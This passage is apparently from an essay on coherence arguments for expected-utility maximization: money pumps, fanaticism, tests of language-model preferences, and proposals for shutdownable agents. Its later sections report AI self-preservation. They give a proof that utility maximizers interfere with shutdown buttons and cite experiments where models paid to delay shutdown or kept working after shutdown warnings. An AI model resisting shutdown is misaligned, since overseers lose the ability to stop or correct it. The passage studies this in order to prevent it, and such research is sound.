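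Her agent still has to stick to its plans or sometimes pay to restrict its later choices. Whether that is a defect depends on whether an agent may still take into account possibilities that can no longer occur, and people who disagree about the independence axiom will disagree about that too.

### From rational agents to advanced AI

Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rationality requires, but the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already used similar reasoning to predict how AI systems would behave. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he argued that the preferences of any agent without vulnerabilities "must be representable by a utility function". In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he wrote that a system can always represent its preferences by expected utility "unless the system has 'vulnerabilities' which cause it to lose resources without benefit". An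 AI system that could modify itself would have a reason to remove such vulnerabilities, so Omohundro expected it to end up maximizing expected utility.

Yudkowsky gave the example of Alice, who has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples for nothing. Yudkowsky argued that she could have avoided this by trading at consistent rates, which amount to a utility for each fruit. He then asked what an advanced machine intelligence would look like to us if we couldn't see it going around in circles. He answered that there is "pretty much one obvious candidate: Probabilities, utility functions, and expected utility".

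He qualified his argument by saying that perfect consistency usually requires too much computation, although humans might not be able to spot the mistakes that a very capable system still made. He also said that his examples were not proofs. He relied on the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for the step to expected utility.

The coherence argument is that advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility because agents that do not are vulnerable to avoidable losses. People who make this argument often go on to predict that such systems will seek power and resist being shut down.

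### Thornley's objection

In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that no theorem supports the coherence argument. The argument needs a theorem that agents who don't maximize expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies, which are worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley reviewed the theorems that people had cited and found that none of them proves this.

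The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey start from axioms about preference and do not involve losses. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability can be led into bets that guarantee a loss. But these arguments, like Cox's theorem, restrict only degrees of belief, so an agent whose degrees of belief obey those laws can still violate the axioms of preference.

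The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy for choosing actions in response to observations is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every possible set of circumstances a positive probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences over actions in each set of circumstances are complete and transitive, so it does not apply to an agent with preferential gaps. Omohundro also overlooked completeness in his derivation.

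A money pump might support the completeness axiom. Suppose an agent owns a Fabergé egg, A, and has no preference between it and a wedding album, B. It also has no preference between B and A−, the egg with a dollar less. Someone offers to trade it B for A, and then A− for B. Neither trade goes against its preferences, so it might accept both and end up with A− when it could have kept A.

The agent doesn't have to accept A−, though. Thornley proposed a policy of never taking an option worse than one already turned down. Having given up A, the agent refuses A− and keeps the album, which it does not consider worse than A−. He also argued that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers. Such an agent gives up A only if at least one later option is no worse than A, so the policy always leaves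 it something to choose. The policy also never rules out an option while allowing a worse one. If it rules out B, the agent must prefer A to B. If the agent also prefers B to C, then by transitivity it prefers A to C, so the policy rules out C too.

Gustafsson has a longer pump that does force an agent with gaps to pay, if it ignores what it turned down earlier. The agent starts with A and is offered A minus $1, then A minus $2, then B, then B minus $1. As before, it can swap only once. It has no preference between any version of A and either version of B. At the final offer it might take B minus $1, so it takes B at the third offer to avoid that risk. At the second offer it might therefore choose either A minus $2 or B. To avoid the risk of ending up with A minus $2, it accepts the first offer and pays a dollar for nothing. Thornley's policy defeats this pump as well. An agent that has turned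 down B will not take B minus $1, so it can safely refuse every offer and keep A.

Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, continuity and the full independence axiom all assume completeness. Thornley concluded that if completeness fails, money pumps have established none of the other axioms. This is true of the axioms in the form the theorem requires, but Gustafsson's money pumps against circular preferences and Allais preferences don't assume completeness. An agent can avoid both kinds of preferences and still not maximize expected utility.

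### Replies to Thornley

Some readers largely agreed with Thornley about the mathematics but thought the definition of "coherence theorem" was too narrow. They argued that every theorem has conditions, and an informal summary need not list them all. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Coherence theorems* uses the term for a broad class of results that connect consistent behaviour with a mathematical structure. Thornley replied that people can use the term however they like, but the prediction about AI needs a theorem showing that agents that avoid dominated strategies maximize expected utility, and completeness must be either assumed or derived.

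Gustafsson would call the policy unjustified. When the agent in his longer pump reaches the last offer, B is no longer available, and the agent has no preference between A and B minus $1. It is hard to see why taking B minus $1 would then be irrational. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, while Thornley is asking whether the axioms will apply to advanced AI. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) argues that it matters little whether resolute choice is irrational, as long as developers can train an AI system to choose resolutely. This argument shows that an agent that avoids losses need not have complete preferences, but it doesn't show which preferences training will produce.

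A more serious worry is that agents with gaps in their preferences would do better by closing them. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell imagine two people, John and David, who share a pizza and swap it only when both agree. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. They may get stuck with mushroom, because John would veto a swap to anchovy and David would veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

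Before any offers arrive, John and David can agree that John will give up his veto with one probability and David with another. If they choose the probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before, the only change is that they get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, so both gain. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a single agent with such gaps in its preferences also has an incentive to complete them. They present this argument as a sketch and acknowledge that it assumes agents look ahead when making the contract but not when trading. It also assumes that an agent with a gap keeps what it has, whereas Thornley assumes that it chooses at random.

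Petersen (2023, *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*) proves that an agent can avoid dominated plans without completing its preferences. At each point, the agent excludes any acceptable plan that is worse than another plan that was available earlier. An agent following a plan can appear to have a preference that it lacks. For example, if a mule that cannot compare hay with water arbitrarily picks one and walks towards it, we can then predict where it will end up, even though it could just as well have picked the other. If options appear that the agent had never considered, its past choices can settle some of the gaps in its preferences, and Petersen proves a limit on how many.

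Wentworth replied that this only moves the completion of preferences to the start, because once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete. The system's actual behavior matters more to the people affected by it than what it might have done. Petersen's result still refutes the claim that avoiding losses requires complete preferences. But Yudkowsky predicted how an advanced system would look to us, and someone watching a single run may be unable to tell Petersen's agent from an expected utility maximizer.

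### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Gustafsson found no true money pump for continuity. Someone who would accept no risk of death for a second candy bar would pay the same fixed sum to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk as a one-in-ten risk, which looks unwise but doesn't guarantee a loss. Gustafsson adds that an agent that infinitely preferred one outcome to another would pay any finite sum for the slightest increase in its chance of getting the preferred outcome, which "seems fanatic". Agents that satisfy all four axioms can behave in much the same way, which is the main hypothetical case against the theory.

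Suppose you have a sure good and are offered a series of trades, each of which multiplies the payoff by 10 but cuts the chance of getting it by 1%. Each trade multiplies the expected value by 9.9, so if you maximize expected value, you accept every one. After 1,000 trades, your chance of getting anything is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so you will almost certainly end up with nothing.

Fanaticism is the view that, for any sure good and any probability above zero, some payoff is so large that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the sure good. Expected utility theory implies fanaticism if utility has no upper limit. Suppose getting nothing has a utility of 0 and the sure good has a utility of u. For any probability p above zero, there is a payoff with a utility above u/p, so a gamble that gives this payoff with probability p and otherwise nothing has an expected utility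 above u.

Diminishing utility doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the first payoff has a utility of 1 and each tenfold increase adds 1 more, as with a logarithm, the agent stops after about 100 steps, with a 37% chance of success. But a logarithm has no upper limit, so the agent would still accept a 0.00004 chance of a large enough payoff.

An upper limit on utility solves this problem. If no outcome has a utility above 100, a sure outcome with a utility of 1 beats every gamble that has less than a 1% chance of success and a utility of 0 otherwise. But the limit also makes an agent extremely cautious near it. An agent with a sure outcome of utility 99 will refuse any gamble with a 2% chance of utility 0, however good the other outcome is, because the gamble's expected utility is at most 98% of 100, or 98.

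The axioms for finite lotteries allow utility to be bounded or unbounded, since an agent that maximizes the expectation of any utility function satisfies them. Continuity is compatible with fanaticism because it only implies that, for any given payoff, a small enough chance of it is not worth a sure good. A fanatical agent can accept this and still prefer any fixed chance, however small, to the sure good if the payoff is large enough. Savage's full set of axioms also covers acts with infinitely many possible consequences, and Peter Fishburn later proved that these axioms require utility to be bounded.

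Yudkowsky described a version of this problem in 2007 and called it Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill a vast number of simulated people if you refuse. You are almost certain the stranger is lying, but the mugger can name a number large enough to outweigh your doubts. One answer is that you should assign lower probabilities to larger threats. If the probability falls faster than the stakes rise, naming a larger number won't help the mugger. But expected utility theory doesn't require you to assign probabilities this way, and doing so doesn't help with the 1,000 steps, where the probabilities are given.

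In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue that every theory of such choices has a serious drawback. If each step is an improvement and betterness is transitive, the last gamble is better than the sure good, and they call a theory that implies this reckless. A theory that avoids this by rejecting some step is timid, meaning it allows an agent to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. The remaining option is to reject transitivity, but an agent that accepts every step and still prefers the sure good to the last gamble has circular preferences, so someone could money-pump it.

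Hayden Wilkinson accepts the reckless answer in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). He argues that if the total moral value of the world has an upper limit, whether you should take a risk to help people today can depend on how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley. Their lives affect how close the total is to the limit. It seems absurd to study ancient history to make that decision. Worse, you might reject a gamble even though you know you would accept it whatever you learned about that history.

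Jeffrey Sanford Russell replies in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2024) that the general principle behind this last complaint is inconsistent with fanaticism. The principle is that if you would prefer one option whatever you learned, you should prefer it now. In the St Petersburg game, for example, a ticket has a 1/2 chance of paying 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of paying 4, a 1/8 chance of paying 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. Whatever the ticket pays, an agent with unbounded utility would give up the winnings and a dollar more for a fresh ticket. By the principle, before learning what its ticket pays, the agent should already prefer to pay a dollar to swap it for an identical one. Russell finds that restricted versions of the principle can still support fanaticism, but he considers all the remaining consistent views very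 strange.

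## Tests on language models and trained agents

The coherence argument predicts how advanced AI systems will behave, and researchers can test parts of that prediction on existing systems. In most experiments, they ask language models to choose between outcomes or gambles. In a few, they train agents to violate completeness, in the hope that such agents won't resist being shut down.

### What a test has to rule out

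In 2018, the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour maximizes expected utility for some utility function over whole histories of the world. One of his examples was a robot that constantly twitches. If every history in which the robot always twitches has a utility of 1 and every other history has a utility of 0, the robot is a perfect expected utility maximizer. The same construction works for any agent if the histories in which it does exactly what it would do anyway have a utility of 1 and all others have 0. So even if advanced AI systems maximize expected utility, it doesn't follow that they will pursue goals in the outside world, let alone seek power.

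Katja Grace replied in 2021 that coherence arguments still describe a force towards goal-directed behaviour, because a system that already cares about some outcomes, but inconsistently, will lose things it cares about, which gives it a reason to pursue them more consistently. John Wentworth replied that the arguments have content once losses can be measured in something, such as money. An agent that pays $3 to end up where it started is $3 poorer, even if going round in circles maximises some utility function over histories.

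Both replies avoid Shah's construction, without refuting it, by assuming that the agent cares about particular things, such as money, and not just about its own movements. A test has to do the same by fixing the list of outcomes before anyone sees the choices, so that nobody can split outcomes afterwards to excuse a violation.

### Rankings of outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fixed a list of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer, and repeated the questions with the order swapped. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), choosing the numbers that best fit the rule

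P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The rule treats occasional reversals as noise, which should be most common when two outcomes are close in utility.

The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen trios of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. The models' valuations of lotteries also moved closer to the average utility of the prizes, even when the question gave no probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities for the individual candidates. Some fitted utilities were ones no developer would have chosen. GPT-4o, for example, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives.

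Mazeika and colleagues treated decisive answers as a sign of completeness. But when a model can only answer A or B, its answer can't show a preferential gap. To find one, an experimenter has to improve one of the options slightly and ask again.

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) did improve the options, although its purpose was to look for inconsistency. It took 100 statements from the same list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. Models compared every version with the same 30 rival statements, 20 times each. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B, so A's win rate should never fall as A gets better. On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the weakest-to-strongest sequences passed this test. When the models compared two versions of the same statement, they picked the stronger one 97.3%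 of the time, so they could tell which was better.

Larger models did not reliably do better. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 Mini passed 74.3% of the time, compared with 58.6% for the full GPT-5.4. Reasoning raised the pass rate for all three sizes of GPT-5.4 but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

The test is strict, since a single different answer out of 20 can make a sequence fail, and sequences that never fall fitted the results closely on average. But a model that ignores the improvements altogether still passes, because a flat win rate never falls. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, at 80.1% with reasoning, but its win rates were notably flat, and it had also written the test material. A preferential gap could also produce flat win rates. Ajayi and colleagues report that win rates were mostly near 0 or 1, not near one half, but this is weak evidence against gaps because they used a setting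 that makes a model give its most likely answer nearly every time.

The two studies are compatible. A noisy utility function predicts most of a capable model's choices between outcomes, but the remaining errors are common enough that one choice does not reliably predict a closely related one.

### Choices about money

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, wrote a separate test for each of the four axioms:

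- For completeness, they asked each question twice with the order of the options swapped, such as $100 today or $105 tomorrow. A model failed if its choice changed or it called the options incomparable.
- For transitivity, they looked for cycles among three options, such as telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that costs one, and staying silent.
- For continuity, they offered $20 for sure against a chance of $30 (otherwise $10), and raised the chance in steps of five percentage points. A model passed if it switched to the gamble only once.
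- For independence, they checked whether mixing both options with the same third lottery reversed a preference.

Models that generated reasoning before they answered complied more often, across model families and sizes. However, the prompts for continuity and independence told the model to maximize its monetary gain, so a model could pass by doing arithmetic. One independence question offered a 67% chance of $30 or a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The first option is at least as good however the lottery turns out, so an agent following Lara Buchak's theory, which rejects independence, would also pass. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that continuity places no restriction on choices among a finite set of options. The continuity questions instead test whether a model responds sensibly to better odds.

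Without instructions, the reasoning models mostly maximized expected money, and Qwen3 showed little of the loss aversion or probability weighting that people show. But telling Qwen3 to act afraid made it turn down almost every gamble. Any utility function fitted to such a model therefore describes the model together with its prompt.

Most of the models also nearly always preferred an urn with known 50/50 odds to one with unknown odds. That doesn't violate Savage's axioms by itself, because a model could think the winning colour was rarer in the unknown urn. To show a violation, the experimenters would also have had to offer a bet on the other colour. According to Andrews, nobody appears to have run a full test of subjective expected utility on language models, with beliefs and utilities inferred together.

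Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments described by expected return and risk, answering with a single letter. The models' choices were almost perfectly transitive, and they almost never chose an investment that was worse on both counts. But how strongly a model favoured an option could change when the option was moved to a different place in the list or when a plainly worse third option was added. When two investments were close, this was enough to change the choice. All twelve models were risk-averse, unlike the reasoning models that maximized expected money, so a model's attitude to risk may depend on the task and on whether it can reason first.

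Developers also use language models to estimate what a user would want. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a user's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels. They asked the models for the most the user would pay for an item, and for how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the user indifferent between two offers. Suppose two flights each cost $250, and a model answers that the user would pay up to $400 for the first and $300 for the second. It should also answer that the second would have to be $100 cheaper to make the user indifferent. The models' answers disagreed by large amounts, especially between the two kinds of question, and averaging over repeated questions did not remove the disagreement. The test assumes that an extra dollar matters equally to the user at every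 price, which the axioms don't require but which is a mild assumption for purchases of this size.

Such inconsistencies can cost money. According to Andrews, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025), money pumps can exploit language models' intransitive preferences, and Dutch books can exploit their incoherent probabilities. The researchers also reduced the problem by correcting the models' outputs afterwards. This fits the claim that avoidable losses create pressure towards consistency, although here the pressure acts on the people who build and use the models.

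### Do the fitted utilities motivate anything?

The coherence argument matters for safety because a utility maximizer would act on its utilities, not just report them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do this. They first had seven models choose between outcomes in four areas. Three areas concerned saving the lives of different groups (followers of different religions, people from different countries, and animals of different species), and the fourth concerned adopting different policies. As in the earlier work, the choices were consistent, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held out from the fitting.

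The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described the task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The researchers ran every task in pairs that differed only in this outcome. One outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other language models, which did not see the promised outcomes, judged which entry in each pair was better.

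Across 8,400 pairs, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

This null result could mean that the models couldn't write any better or that the judges couldn't detect better writing. To check, Zhou and Ackerman added a plain instruction to try hard to one prompt in each pair. Those entries won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. Part of the difference was length, since the incident reports grew by about 66 words, but the entries also scored better on measures such as translation fluency. Even calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced a win rate of 61.2%.

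An instruction to try hard helped, even though the prize in that comparison was funding for a treatment at a children's hospital. This counts against another possible explanation, that effort does not lower the agent's utility. If that were so, an expected utility maximizer would do its best for any prize it would rather win than lose. The two entries would then tie, but the instruction could not have helped.

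The models may not have believed in the prize, or may have judged that extra effort would hardly affect who won. But they did not ignore it entirely, since entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor when the sponsor would fund something harmful. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid the harmful causes used in the test, so this result looks more like a trained reaction to harmful requests than a weighing of outcomes.

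Mazeika and colleagues had found some evidence that models act on their utilities. In open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But answering these questions still means judging which outcome is better. Zhou and Ackerman also cite an experiment by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. In expected utility theory, one utility function covers everything an agent chooses, including how hard it works. The models tested so far rank outcomes fairly consistently when asked for a judgement, but there is little sign that the same rankings drive the rest of their behaviour.

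### Why complete preferences make shutdown hard

Future agents may be more unified, and some researchers want to influence their preferences. Thornley proposes training agents to violate completeness so that people can always shut them down.

Suppose that an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, in which case someone will press it with probability g, or interfere and lower that probability to f. Let U be the lottery it expects if nobody presses the button and P the lottery it expects if somebody does. For an expected utility maximizer that doesn't care about the button itself, interfering is better than leaving it alone by

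(g − f) × [u(U) − u(P)].

This is positive whenever the agent prefers U to P, however slightly. If it prefers P, it will try to get the button pressed. Thornley proved the same conclusion using only a weak form of independence.

The agent leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between U and P. If its preferences are complete, it must be exactly indifferent between them, which will be rare. If it has a preferential gap instead, it can still lack a preference when one option gets slightly better or worse.

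Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the proof but doubts that it shows much about catastrophes. A request to shut down gives the agent new information, so an agent that cares about human preferences, or takes the request as a sign that something terrible is about to happen, may prefer to shut down once asked. Thorstad argues that the theorem yields dangerous agents only if we also assume that they will be badly confused about what people want or largely indifferent to it. That is a fair description of what the theorem leaves open, but Thornley's proposal is meant as a safeguard for the case where training has produced such an agent.

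### Training agents to have gaps

A trajectory is a possible life of an agent, from the start until shutdown. Thornley proposes that an agent should have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. It might prefer a ten-step trajectory that earns its user more money to one that earns less, but it would have no preference between any ten-step trajectory and any twenty-step one. Here, having no preference between two trajectories means choosing between them at random.

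Together with some further conditions, this implies that the agent never makes a sacrifice to change how long it runs. Suppose it would score 10 in a short run and 30 in a long one, each with a probability of 50%. It could make the long run 90% likely, but it would then score only 9 in a short run and 28 in a long one. Its expected score would rise from 20 to 26.1, so an agent that maximized its expected score would make the change. An agent with Thornley's preferences compares short runs with short runs and long runs with long runs. It refuses because the change lowers its score in both.

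Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to behave this way with a reward that discourages repetition. The agent goes through the same situation many times in a row. In round i, it receives

λ^(n − (i−1)/k) × c/m,

where c is its score, m is the highest score possible for the length it chose, k is the number of available lengths, n is how often it has already chosen this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Say λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in the first two rounds. In the third round, a perfect long run earns 0.9 and a perfect short run about 1.11. Because the agent can't remember its earlier choices, it can't simply alternate, and the best it can do is to choose each length half the time. Dividing by m means that a long run earns no extra reward for offering more. The agent therefore learns to keep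 choosing at random even when one length offers much more than the other, which is a preferential gap and not indifference.

The researchers first trained simple agents that collect coins on a grid and can press a button to delay shutdown. On new grids, these agents chose largely at random whether to delay shutdown. They also collected 11% to 18% more of the coins available in their chosen time than conventionally trained agents did.

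The researchers then fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts that offered a good and a bad option for each of two lengths. Before training, Qwen chose a long option 99.5% of the time and Llama 78.9%. Afterwards, both chose a long option about half the time and almost never picked a bad option.

The harder test used 500 prompts of a kind the models had not seen in training, in which they could pay to make a later shutdown more likely. As in the example above, paying raised the expected score but lowered the score for each length. After training, the mean probability of paying fell from 0.62 to 0.30 in Qwen and from 0.42 to 0.23 in Llama. Paying was the most likely answer on more than half of the prompts for both models before training, but on 0.6% of the prompts for Qwen and none for Llama afterwards.

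These results show that developers can train a specific violation of completeness into a model and that some of the expected consequences follow. But an agent that fully met the condition would never pay, and these models still paid about a quarter of the time. Llama also overgeneralized. It was reluctant to delay shutdown even on control prompts where doing so improved the score for every length, a reluctance the proposal does not require. Qwen mostly behaved as intended on the controls.

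Thorstad objects that agents with no preference about how long a run lasts give up too much performance. On one grid, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. A conventional agent presses the button and collects both coins. An agent with no preference about length presses it half the time, and would do the same even if a longer run let it collect a thousand coins. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness does not capture this loss, because it compares an agent only with the best it could have done in a run of the same length.

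Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They accept that their agent collects fewer coins because an agent that did well on that measure would have to reliably choose longer runs, and an agent with that preference may resist shutdown. On the grid, the unwillingness to keep itself running that makes the agent safer also makes it forgo the extra coins. The loss should be smaller where people decide how long an agent runs, because they can leave a useful one switched on. The researchers have not yet tested how well such agents perform on a score that isn't adjusted for run length.

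Whether this training is worth its drawbacks also depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it. Thorstad considers the evidence thin. In an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, three of thirteen models kept working on maths problems in 88% to 95% of trials after a warning that the next step would shut them down. Asking them to comply cut this to 2% or less in two of them, but only to 72% in the third, Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. In these experiments, though, shutdown would only have stopped the models from finishing some maths problems.
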